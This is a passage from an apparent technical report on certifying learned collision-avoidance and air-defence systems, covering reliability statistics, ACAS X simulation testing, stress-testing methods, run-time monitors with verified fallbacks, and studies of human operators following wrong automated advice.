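Most proofs about collision avoidance leave out noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that manoeuvre freely, so an assessor has to test how a system handles them. But a test without failures rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred during the test.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is

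(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system completes n encounters without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate p is the value at which that result would have only a 5 percent chance. The chance of no failures is about e^(−np). Setting this to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n. After 1,000 encounters without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

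To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, a system would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying without a break. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. A fleet shortens the wait, as these figures for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each show:

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
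|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (false advisories) | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million (missing or incorrect advisories) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic failures) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The middle row is optimistic, because most flight hours contain no encounter and so hardly test the advisories. The system would also have to fly with passengers on board before anyone knew whether it met the limit.

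*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines and rejects the usual ways around this problem. Running more copies is not enough. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

Another idea is to track how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and to extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the recorded fixes. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after fixing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

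Running three versions of a program written by separate teams and taking the majority output helps only if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, over 300 times too low. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

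Their one exception is a system that rarely has to act and that testers can run much faster than real time. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 114 years or more to 1.3 years on a single machine. A collision avoidance system partly fits this exception, since its decisions matter only in encounters and a computer can simulate millions of those.

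### What earlier evidence can save

An assessor usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as the developers' good record or a proof that excludes some failures. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* to work out how much the prior evidence helps.

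With no prior evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Someone who already believed that the system had an even chance of running for a million hours could, under one simple form of that belief, raise the figure to 1,001,000. Nearly all the confidence in the second case comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs evidence of its own.

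A developer's record is rarely strong enough to provide confidence that the next system will work. If all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8 percent chance of failing. Proofs provide more confidence, as long as their assumptions hold.

Later work uses conservative Bayesian methods, which rely only on the beliefs an assessor can justify and assume the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that adding convenient assumptions is dangerous when a test has few or no failures, because the assumptions then largely determine the result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that fairly high prior confidence can reduce the testing to a feasible amount, but only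 if every test uses the same version of the software. Testing of a learned system must therefore start over each time the system is retrained.

The tests must also be independent, or the assessor must account for the correlation between them. A radar track with 3,000 observations is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that testing such a system is futile without enough confidence beforehand, because good results eventually lower confidence in it. Good results presumably have this effect because a long run of successes can also mean that the tests were too similar.

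A failure during testing also increases the number of tests needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a calculation that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely before testing begins. By that method, reaching 95 percent confidence that a system will handle its next 1,000 demands without failure takes about 19,000 tests if none fails and about 38,500 if one does. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to explain a failure away, fix it and start counting again.

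Engineers can avoid part of the problem by designing systems that need less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which safety software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests can support that figure, and separate safeguards have to provide any further reliability the system needs.

### The four sources of ACAS X test encounters

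Developers of ACAS X tested each version of the logic on encounters from four sources, each suited to a different question:

| Source | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed radar encounters | Over 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had alerted, from 21 busy US terminal areas | Counting unnecessary alerts in normal traffic |
| Encounter models | Millions of generated encounters, based on nine months of US radar data, with a European model as a further check | Estimating collision risk |
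| Procedure-specific models | Particular procedures, such as parallel approaches, with pilot and controller mistakes added | Finding trouble in one kind of operation |
| Stress tests | Tracks from before TCAS, altered to go beyond anything in the recordings | Checking very unlikely and difficult encounters |

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of alternating testing and design in 15 months. The first version of the logic reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Repeated tuning can fit the logic to the test encounters, so an assessor should ask for final results on encounters that were not used for tuning.

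### Results against TCAS, 2012 to 2018

The 2012 prototype had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS, and gave 40 percent fewer alerts. Kochenderfer and colleagues report the safety gain as 47 percent in one place and 54 percent in another. Their risk ratios imply a 46 percent reduction in risk, and 54 percent is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

Those figures are now history. The latest published validation results date from 2018, when the standard for ACAS Xa was finished. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce them from an FAA presentation:

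| Test | Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 prototype | Risk ratio | 0.090 | 0.048 | 46% |
| 2013 prototype | Risk ratio | 0.036 | 0.015 | 59% |
| 2018, US encounter model, 6 million encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 2018, SAVAL set, 75 million encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 2018, SA01 set, 100,000 encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 411 | 187 | 54% |

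The 2018 version also gave 52 percent fewer alerts than TCAS and 46 percent fewer reversals in replayed traffic.

On the two largest encounter sets, the safety advantage is much smaller than in the early papers. Tuning the logic to disturb pilots less may have removed some of it, or the encounters may have been different. The risk ratio for TCAS fell from 0.090 to 0.036 between the first two tests, which suggests that the test conditions changed. A risk ratio depends on the encounters and assumptions as well as the system, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

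Holland and colleagues also separated two kinds of near collision that a single risk ratio combines: "unresolved" ones, which would have happened anyway, and "induced" ones, which the system causes. An assessor should ask for the risk of each. The 2013 prototype's induced risk was 0.8 percent of the risk without any system, half the figure for TCAS, but more than half of the near collisions that remained with ACAS X were induced.

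No record from airline service exists to check any of these results, since no airline was flying ACAS X by mid-2026.

### How random testing misses rare failures

After searching backward from collisions to find faults in the experimental ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran also tried to find such faults by random simulation. They ran 100 batches of simulations in each of two settings. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, the number that earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks.

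When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, it contained 0.07, because a collision then also required the right timing. If unsafe encounters occur independently, the chance that a batch contains none is

e^(−0.07) = 0.93

A tester who ran one batch in the second setting would therefore have had a 93 percent chance of seeing no failures, even though the system was unsafe. The tester would need about 43 batches, or 64 million encounters, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

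Even the failures that random testing finds can wrongly suggest that a system is safe under other conditions. In the first setting, all the unsafe encounters in 150 million simulations involved an aircraft flying at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. In the second setting, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 feet per second.

### Importance sampling

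Random testing spends most of its effort on easy encounters. Importance sampling deliberately generates too many dangerous ones and then corrects for the excess. Each simulated encounter x receives a weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. To estimate the failure rate, the tester adds up the weights of the encounters that failed and divides by the total number of encounters.

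Suppose an intruder climbs suddenly in one encounter in 10,000, and the system fails in 1 percent of those encounters and in no others. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a tester would need 500 million random simulations to see about 500 failures.

Now the tester makes the intruder climb suddenly in half of 100,000 simulations. The 50,000 climbs produce about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is

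500 × 0.0002 / 100,000 = 1 in a million

which is the right answer, with the same precision, from 5,000 times fewer simulations.

The method depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the system also fails in one ordinary encounter in a million, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then two in a million, but there is a 95 percent chance that the second kind of failure would not occur in the test's 50,000 ordinary encounters. The estimate would then stay at one in a million, and its narrow margin of error would make it look reliable.

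Some newer methods let a program choose where to concentrate the tests. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, use one for a camera system that helps aircraft land. The method fits a simple approximation to the results so far, uses it to pick new test conditions, and estimates the probability of failure by importance sampling. It relies less on human guesses, but can still miss a small area of failure far from any test point.

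### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. This is useful because almost any collision avoidance system fails if the other pilot behaves strangely enough. A collision that requires only two rare events deserves designers' attention, but they can do little about one that requires ten.

The method turns the search into a game for a learning program. At each second of a simulated encounter, the program picks the number that sets the simulator's random events, such as whether a pilot starts to turn. It earns points as follows:

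- A near collision earns a large bonus.
- If the aircraft miss each other, the program loses points in proportion to the distance between them at their closest.
- At every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of what happened, so unlikely events carry a penalty.

Two events with a probability of 1 percent each would lower the score by 9.2 points, and ten would lower it by 46. The program simulates thousands of encounters, often returning to promising openings but still trying new ones. It needs no access to the logic under test, which suited Lee and colleagues because the FAA had given them ACAS X only as a compiled program.

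The first 100 searches, each from a different starting position, involved two aircraft, and 18 of them found a near collision. With three aircraft, 25 out of 100 did. The program searched for ways to cause a collision every time, so these figures are not failure rates.

In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft instead of from above it, and the reversal came too late. Other cases involved very fast turns, or pilots who first manoeuvred against the advisory. Lee and colleagues judged most of these extremely unlikely in practice.

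The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in coordination. ACAS X aircraft coordinate in pairs which one climbs and which one descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases all three receive contradictory messages, so they hold the same vertical speed and stay at the same height. The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it.

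Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, running both systems side by side from 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 near collisions from ten of those positions. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, they found 39 near collisions from 22 positions. Comparing the number of starting positions is fairer, since near collisions from the same start are closely related. This comparison is consistent with the other evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

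The encounters in which ACAS X did worse also show the downside of its lower alert rate. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS alerted both crews early enough, but ACAS X waited longer, and its instruction to level off came too late.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist, because the program may have missed one. The program also searches only the events that the simulator varies. In these simulations, the sensors were perfect and every pilot obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones, so the searches could not find failures caused by a faulty altimeter or a crew that ignored its instructions.

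### When the simulator is wrong

Running more simulations reduces the error due to chance but not the error in the simulator. If all encounters in the SAVAL set count equally, ACAS X had about 27,000 near collisions in that set, and chance could shift that count by roughly 1 percent either way. Errors in the assumptions about pilots and sensors could easily shift it by far more.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) measured the effect of such assumptions in a separate simulator developed with Eurocontrol. With ACAS Xa, doubling either the pilots' average delay or the typical altimeter error roughly doubled the probability of a near collision. TCAS was generally less sensitive to these changes.

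With the US encounter model, that doubling would raise the ACAS X figure from 1.7 to about 3.5 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, well above the 2.2 for TCAS when pilots respond promptly. Slow pilots would also make TCAS worse, so ACAS X might still have fewer near collisions, but its rate would be twice the published figure. An assessor should ask for results across the plausible range of each important assumption.

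Simulation testing also requires a way to decide whether each outcome is a failure. Revisiting their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks the results now matter more. That program only has to measure distances for collision avoidance, but for a classifier it needs the true identity of every aircraft, so wrong labels distort its results however many tests are run.

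### What flight and range trials add

Flight trials are far too small to measure a low failure rate. For the first ACAS X flight test, scheduled for August 2013, the FAA planned 12 kinds of encounter as well as scripted conflicts. If crews flew 120 encounters without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be 2.5 percent.

Flight tests are useful for checking what the simulations assumed. The FAA planned to put the new logic into existing TCAS equipment, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the logic. Recorders would capture the sensor data, the true positions of the aircraft, the advisories and the crews' comments. Engineers could then feed the recorded data into the simulator and see whether it gave the same advisories at the same times.

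Trials can also measure the quantities that most affect the results. If 60 pilot response times have a standard deviation of two seconds, their average is accurate to within about half a second, which is enough to tell a five-second delay from a seven-second one. But test pilots expect an alert and will probably respond faster than an airline crew at the end of a long flight, so the trial average is best treated as a lower limit.

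Weapons trials on a test range can also expose frequent failures, as they did with Patriot before the 2003 shootdowns. But 60 engagements without a mistake would not rule out an error rate as high as 5 percent, which would be disastrous among thousands of friendly flights.

### Opponents who adapt

All these calculations are based on the assumption that future encounters will resemble the tested ones. This is a reasonable approximation for airliners, whose pilots try to avoid collisions. But an attacker looks for situations in which a defence fails and then creates them.

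In the importance sampling example, the system failed once in a million encounters because intruders rarely climbed suddenly. Suppose the system is an air defence battery, and a failure means that an attacker gets through. An attacker who learns of the weakness can climb suddenly every time, which raises the failure rate to 1 percent, 10,000 times the tested figure. If the attacker also works out which sudden climbs get through, the rate approaches 100 percent. The rate rises even though the software is unchanged and the original test result was correct for the traffic it covered.

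A failure rate from random tests is not a safe basis for approval when the failures are missed attacks. A directed search is more suitable, but it should penalise what is expensive or difficult for the attacker rather than what is unlikely, since an enemy can choose unlikely manoeuvres. A separate team with a stated amount of time, equipment and knowledge of the system should try to defeat the system, and testers should repeat the exercise after every change. If the team fails, the assessor learns roughly how much effort an attack would take, but cannot convert that into a probability.

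Statistics are more useful for the opposite error, firing at friendly or civil aircraft, because the crews of those aircraft want the battery to identify them correctly. An enemy can still interfere by jamming IFF or flying attacks close to an airline route. Testers should measure the rate of wrongful engagements separately under each kind of interference, and approval should be based on the worst rate an enemy could plausibly cause.

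## Monitoring the system in operation and falling back to a simpler one

Testing can't rule out rare failures in a learned system, but engineers can limit the harm those failures do. In an arrangement called run-time assurance, they add a monitor that checks the learned controller during operation and switches control to a fallback when the system nears a safety limit. The monitor and fallback can be simple enough to verify with methods that aviation already accepts, even if the learned controller is too complex to verify.

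### The parts and the switching rule

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, describes five parts:

- The learned controller does the job while nothing is wrong.
- An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses them. It would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example.
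- The monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the controller's commands or both with set limits.
- One or more fallbacks produce simple commands that engineers have verified.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

The switching rule uses two limits. The outer one is a boundary the aircraft must never cross, and the trigger threshold lies some way inside it. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the fallback takes over and may later return control. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the arrangement has failed.

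A monitor and fallback provide protection only where the monitor can detect the problem and the fallback can still solve it. If the monitor works at any height but the fallback needs at least 1,000 feet, an aircraft at 800 feet has no protection. The standard requires designers to calculate the protected region and limit the system's use to that region.

With this design, developers can change the learned controller after approval with less rework, because the safety evidence rests mainly on the other parts. However, the standard warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller. If the fallback succeeds 98 percent of the time, a system that needs it once in 1,000 hours will crash once in 50,000 hours on average, while one that needs it once in 10 hours will crash once in 500. An assessor should therefore check how often each new version triggers the fallback.

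The current edition, F3269-21, dates from July 2021, and ASTM lists it as active.

### A time budget for pulling out of a dive

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second, so it loses 400 feet of height every second. The fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The delays and the margin here are invented, and the height lost in the pull-up follows from the speed and the g-force:

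| Step | Time | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 0.3 seconds | 120 feet |
| Choose the fallback and switch to it | 0.2 seconds | 80 feet |
| Roll the wings level | 1.0 second | 400 feet |
| Pull up until the aircraft is level | 3.2 seconds | 660 feet |
| Margin for errors in height and terrain data | | 100 feet |
| Total | 4.7 seconds | 1,360 feet |

The monitor must therefore trigger at 1,360 feet or higher, when the aircraft is at least 3.4 seconds from the ground. If it triggers half a second late, the aircraft loses another 200 feet, which is twice the margin, and crashes.

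The monitor has to check whether the fallback would still work from the aircraft's present position and speed. Enforcing only a minimum height of 500 feet would be useless here, because the fallback could no longer succeed once the aircraft reached that height. The height at which the fallback must start varies with the dive, so a fixed threshold would be too late for steep dives or too early for gentle ones.

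### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The best-known working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict a crash, takes control at the last moment, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. It backs up a human pilot rather than a learned controller, in case the pilot has fainted under high g-forces or become disoriented.

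Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each was written. A count of saves doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. According to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), the F-16 version was still being expanded and upgraded in May 2026.

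Testing this fallback is much easier than testing a learned controller for rare errors, because testers can trigger the fallback on purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during early F-16 trials. If all of them worked, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.2 percent in the conditions tested.

The designers of the collision avoidance system put doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft first, not interfering with the mission second, and avoiding a collision third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system.

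To find out how early an activation pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The developers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the earliest activation pilots would accept and the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground. In the invented dive, the roll and the pull-up need 1,060 feet, so that last moment comes at 1,060 feet. If pilots accept an activation up to one second earlier, the system may trigger at up to 1,460 feet, so the 1,360-foot threshold is within the budget. A poorer terrain map that needed a 300-foot margin would raise the threshold to 1,560 feet, and pilots would start to complain.

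A version for light aircraft shows how hard it is to prevent crashes without taking control needlessly. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.5 percent of them. When they checked it against recorded data from over 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have taken control needlessly on more than 30 percent of those flights, especially near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose. Most pilots would switch off such a system, but an assessor who saw only the crash-prevention figure would probably approve it.

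### How each type of monitor fails

The simplest monitors check physical limits such as height, speed, g-force and position. They are easy to verify but catch only dangers for which someone has defined a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. The monitor would enforce a minimum distance and keep the aircraft inside its airspace, but it would not keep it out of the other jet's wake, which can cause loss of control if an aircraft stays in it. The designers relied on the network's training and a safety pilot to avoid the wake.

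A second type of monitor is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss some of them as well as raise the false flags discussed earlier. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features that its training task requires. A classifier that can separate all its training examples by speed may never learn to represent an aircraft's shape. The monitor could then fail to flag a new kind of drone that flies at an ordinary speed.

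An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested a monitor on images of handwritten digits for a US Navy project on tracking aircraft on carrier decks. They trained a classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It still got every digit right at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent right at 90 to 120 degrees. A monitor that switched to the fallback for every unfamiliar angle would have intervened needlessly at 10 to 20 degrees. Goodman and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot measure accuracy on live data, because the data are unlabelled, so it has to rely on substitutes such as the network's confidence.

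The third type of monitor compares independent systems and reacts when they disagree. If the systems were trained on the same wrong labels, they may agree on the wrong answer, and the monitor won't react. When they disagree, comparing only two systems doesn't show which is right.

When ACAS X disagrees with TCAS, the learned system may be working as intended. ACAS X delays some alerts that TCAS would give immediately, which prevents unnecessary manoeuvres. A monitor that switched to TCAS at every disagreement would bring those alerts back and remove much of the reason for installing ACAS X. Comparing the two systems is more useful for recording cases that engineers should study than for switching in flight.

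### False switches and shared faults

Every needless switch carries some risk of its own. Suppose a learned controller would cause one accident in 10,000 hours, and a monitor and fallback would prevent 98 percent of these. The monitor checks once a second and triggers falsely once in 10,000 checks, which means 0.36 false switches an hour. Let q be the chance that a false switch causes an accident. The monitor reduces the total risk only if

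0.36 × q < 0.98 / 10,000

so fewer than about one false switch in 3,700 may cause an accident. Pulling up from open ground would easily meet that condition. Turning sharply in crowded airspace might not.

Control may also switch back and forth several times a minute if the learned controller steers towards a boundary and the fallback steers away from it. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until the aircraft is well inside the boundary, which Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design. However, the aircraft then abandons its task for longer after a false switch.

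The monitor also fails if the same fault affects both it and the controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor independently misses one such error in 1,000. A dangerous error then gets past the monitor once in a million hours. If 1 percent of the errors come from a false GPS position that the monitor also uses, those errors alone get past the monitor once in 100,000 hours, which is 10 times as often.

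Hobbs and colleagues list GPS loss as a possible shared cause of a collision, a departure from the permitted airspace and a failed mission. The ASTM standard requires the input manager to check data for consistency, for example by comparing separate measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves. A GPS position that jumps two miles in a second would fail this check. A false position that drifts slowly might pass it, unless the aircraft also has radar or inertial navigation to compare it with.

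### Learned combat agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. Its safety trips turn off the experimental software and restore normal F-16 handling if the aircraft exceeds a preset limit, such as one on airspeed, roll rate or g-force. The limits are well within what the aircraft can withstand, which gives a safety pilot room to recover.

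Between December 2022 and September 2023, machine-learning agents flew the aircraft 21 times in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Agents had earlier beaten human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, such as those that prevent damage to the jet. The first real flights had no major problems, although DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 an agent fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

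Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Two pilots in the cockpit could disengage the agent but did not have to during the dogfights. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision, too little time for a person to notice an error and take over.

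The flights are good evidence that a test team can fly learned agents safely within several layers of protection, but much weaker evidence of the agents' reliability. Even if every flight had used the same software, 21 flights without a takeover would leave a 95 percent upper limit of about 13 percent on the chance of a takeover per flight. The team actually changed an average of about 5,000 lines of code per flight and switched between agents. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that officials also declined to say how often the agents had won.

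*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests did not cover: real-world sensors, contested environments, opponents who don't cooperate, and missions other than air-to-air combat. It describes two follow-up programmes. AIR is to study several agents working together with incomplete information, and VENOM is to use F-16s with ordinary combat equipment. Both matter because the Air Force wants more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and these uncrewed aircraft will have no safety pilot on board.

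Newer results from the X-62A concern the monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 that tested a system called Guardrails. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with those of the fallback, which is a level 180-degree turn:

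command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The computer repeatedly simulates the fallback from the aircraft's present state and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then adds the pilot's and the fallback's commands, weighting the fallback's by λ = e^(−βh) and the pilot's by 1 − λ, so the fallback takes over fully as h shrinks to zero. The constant β sets how late the system intervenes. Suppose λ is 0.75, the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards a boundary, and the fallback commands 10 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft then rolls away at 2.5 degrees per second.

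Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. The aircraft kept to its height and position limits but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The mathematical guarantee applied to a simplified model, in which the aircraft responds to commands more smoothly than the real one. Guardrails also stepped in fairly far above the minimum height, and the aircraft bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against that limit. A faster takeover would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control.

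These flights do not show how well the system would contain a learned agent, which might reach situations a test pilot would not think to create. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a similar system around a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Choosing a fallback when none is safe

Unlike a warehouse robot, an airliner cannot stop when its monitor detects a fault. A fallback that holds altitude and heading gives the crew time, but fuel is limited, so a person or another system must still be able to land the aircraft.

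Collision avoidance is harder than avoiding the ground, because the danger may be above or below. Simply silencing a faulty system can cause a near collision. In the earlier example of a climb advisory between two level aircraft, following the advisory gave 100 feet of separation after 5.6 seconds. Suppose the monitor withdraws it after 3.1 seconds, when the aircraft has gained 39 feet. If the pilot then levels off at a quarter of a g, the aircraft gains another 39 feet and ends up only 78 feet above the other, still close enough for a near mid-air collision.

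The right fallback therefore depends on what has already happened. Before the first advisory, TCAS could take over. Once the pilot has started to climb, it is probably better to keep the climb advisory unless independent data show that it is wrong. The ASTM standard allows several fallbacks and requires an order of priority among them. An assessor should ask for a test of each one at every stage of an encounter.

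A fallback may also need information that is not available. The Air Force's combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft did well in flight tests in 2017. Work on it then stalled because there was no suitable encrypted data link for sharing aircraft positions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

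An air defence battery that holds fire as its fallback may expose the site it defends to attack. Suppose the monitor finds the classifier unreliable, so the battery has only the traffic mix to go on. With the 2003 figures of nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, holding fire has the lower expected loss unless letting a missile through is more than about 4,600 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. In an attack with 100 missiles and 50 friendly flights, holding fire is better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than twice as bad as letting a missile through.

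One compromise is to hold fire on any track that could be an aircraft and let a simple hand-written rule handle tracks too high and fast to be one. That rule would need confirmation from a second radar, since interference produced a false ballistic missile track in 2003. Another compromise is to pass the site's defence to a neighbouring battery. In either case, commanders should choose the fallback before the battle and state the traffic mix it suits.

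### What a monitor can enforce for weapons

A monitor can enforce a limit on a weapon if it can measure the relevant quantity without relying on the learned system. Some useful limits meet that condition:

| Limit | What the monitor needs | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only into a set area | The battery's position and the predicted point of impact | A false GPS position moves the area, or a friendly aircraft is inside it |
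| Fire only during set hours | A reliable clock | The situation changes before the time runs out |
| Never fire at listed sites | The target's coordinates and a current list | The site is missing from the list |
| Never fire at an aircraft with a valid IFF reply | A working interrogator and current codes | A friendly aircraft's transponder has failed |
| Fire at most a set number of missiles an hour | A count of launches | The first launch is a mistake, or a large attack uses up the allowance |

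These limits need a time budget, as a pull-up does. If an interceptor flies for 40 seconds, a check at launch does not cover a friendly aircraft that enters the area 20 seconds later. The monitor has to predict air traffic until impact, or the missile needs a way to abort in flight.

A no-fire list built from the same records that classified the school in Minab as a military site would not have protected it. The monitor would have compared the coordinates correctly and allowed the strike. A limit on launches per hour would not have prevented the 2003 Patriot shootdowns either, because each was a single engagement.

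No monitor can guarantee correct identification. To catch every wrong "hostile" label, it would have to identify aircraft better than the classifier does, in which case the battery should use the monitor as its classifier. A second sensor can catch some of these errors. For example, a camera might recognise a Tornado that did not answer IFF, but it would be of little use in cloud and would also make mistakes. An assessor can therefore give credit for limits on where, when and how often a weapon fires, but still needs separate evidence of how often it will fire at the wrong target within those limits.

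## Testing the people who supervise the system

Since a monitor can't confirm that a weapon is aimed at the right target, developers usually leave that check to a person. The US military's safety standard may then require less checking of the software, so an assessor needs evidence that the person would stop a wrong command.

A person can reliably do so only under four conditions:

- **Time:** The person can notice the error, check it and act before it does harm.
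- **Independent information:** The person can consult evidence that does not share the system's mistake.
- **Authority:** The person can stop the system without asking permission, and won't suffer for a reasonable doubt that turns out to be wrong.
- **Practice:** The person has dealt with errors of this kind before, and has recently done the task without the system.

If each of the four conditions holds in 90 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in only 66 percent. Someone who meets none of them can still give approval, so requiring human approval does not ensure that any of them is met.

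### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow its wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how often people act on wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

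The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and trust in AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

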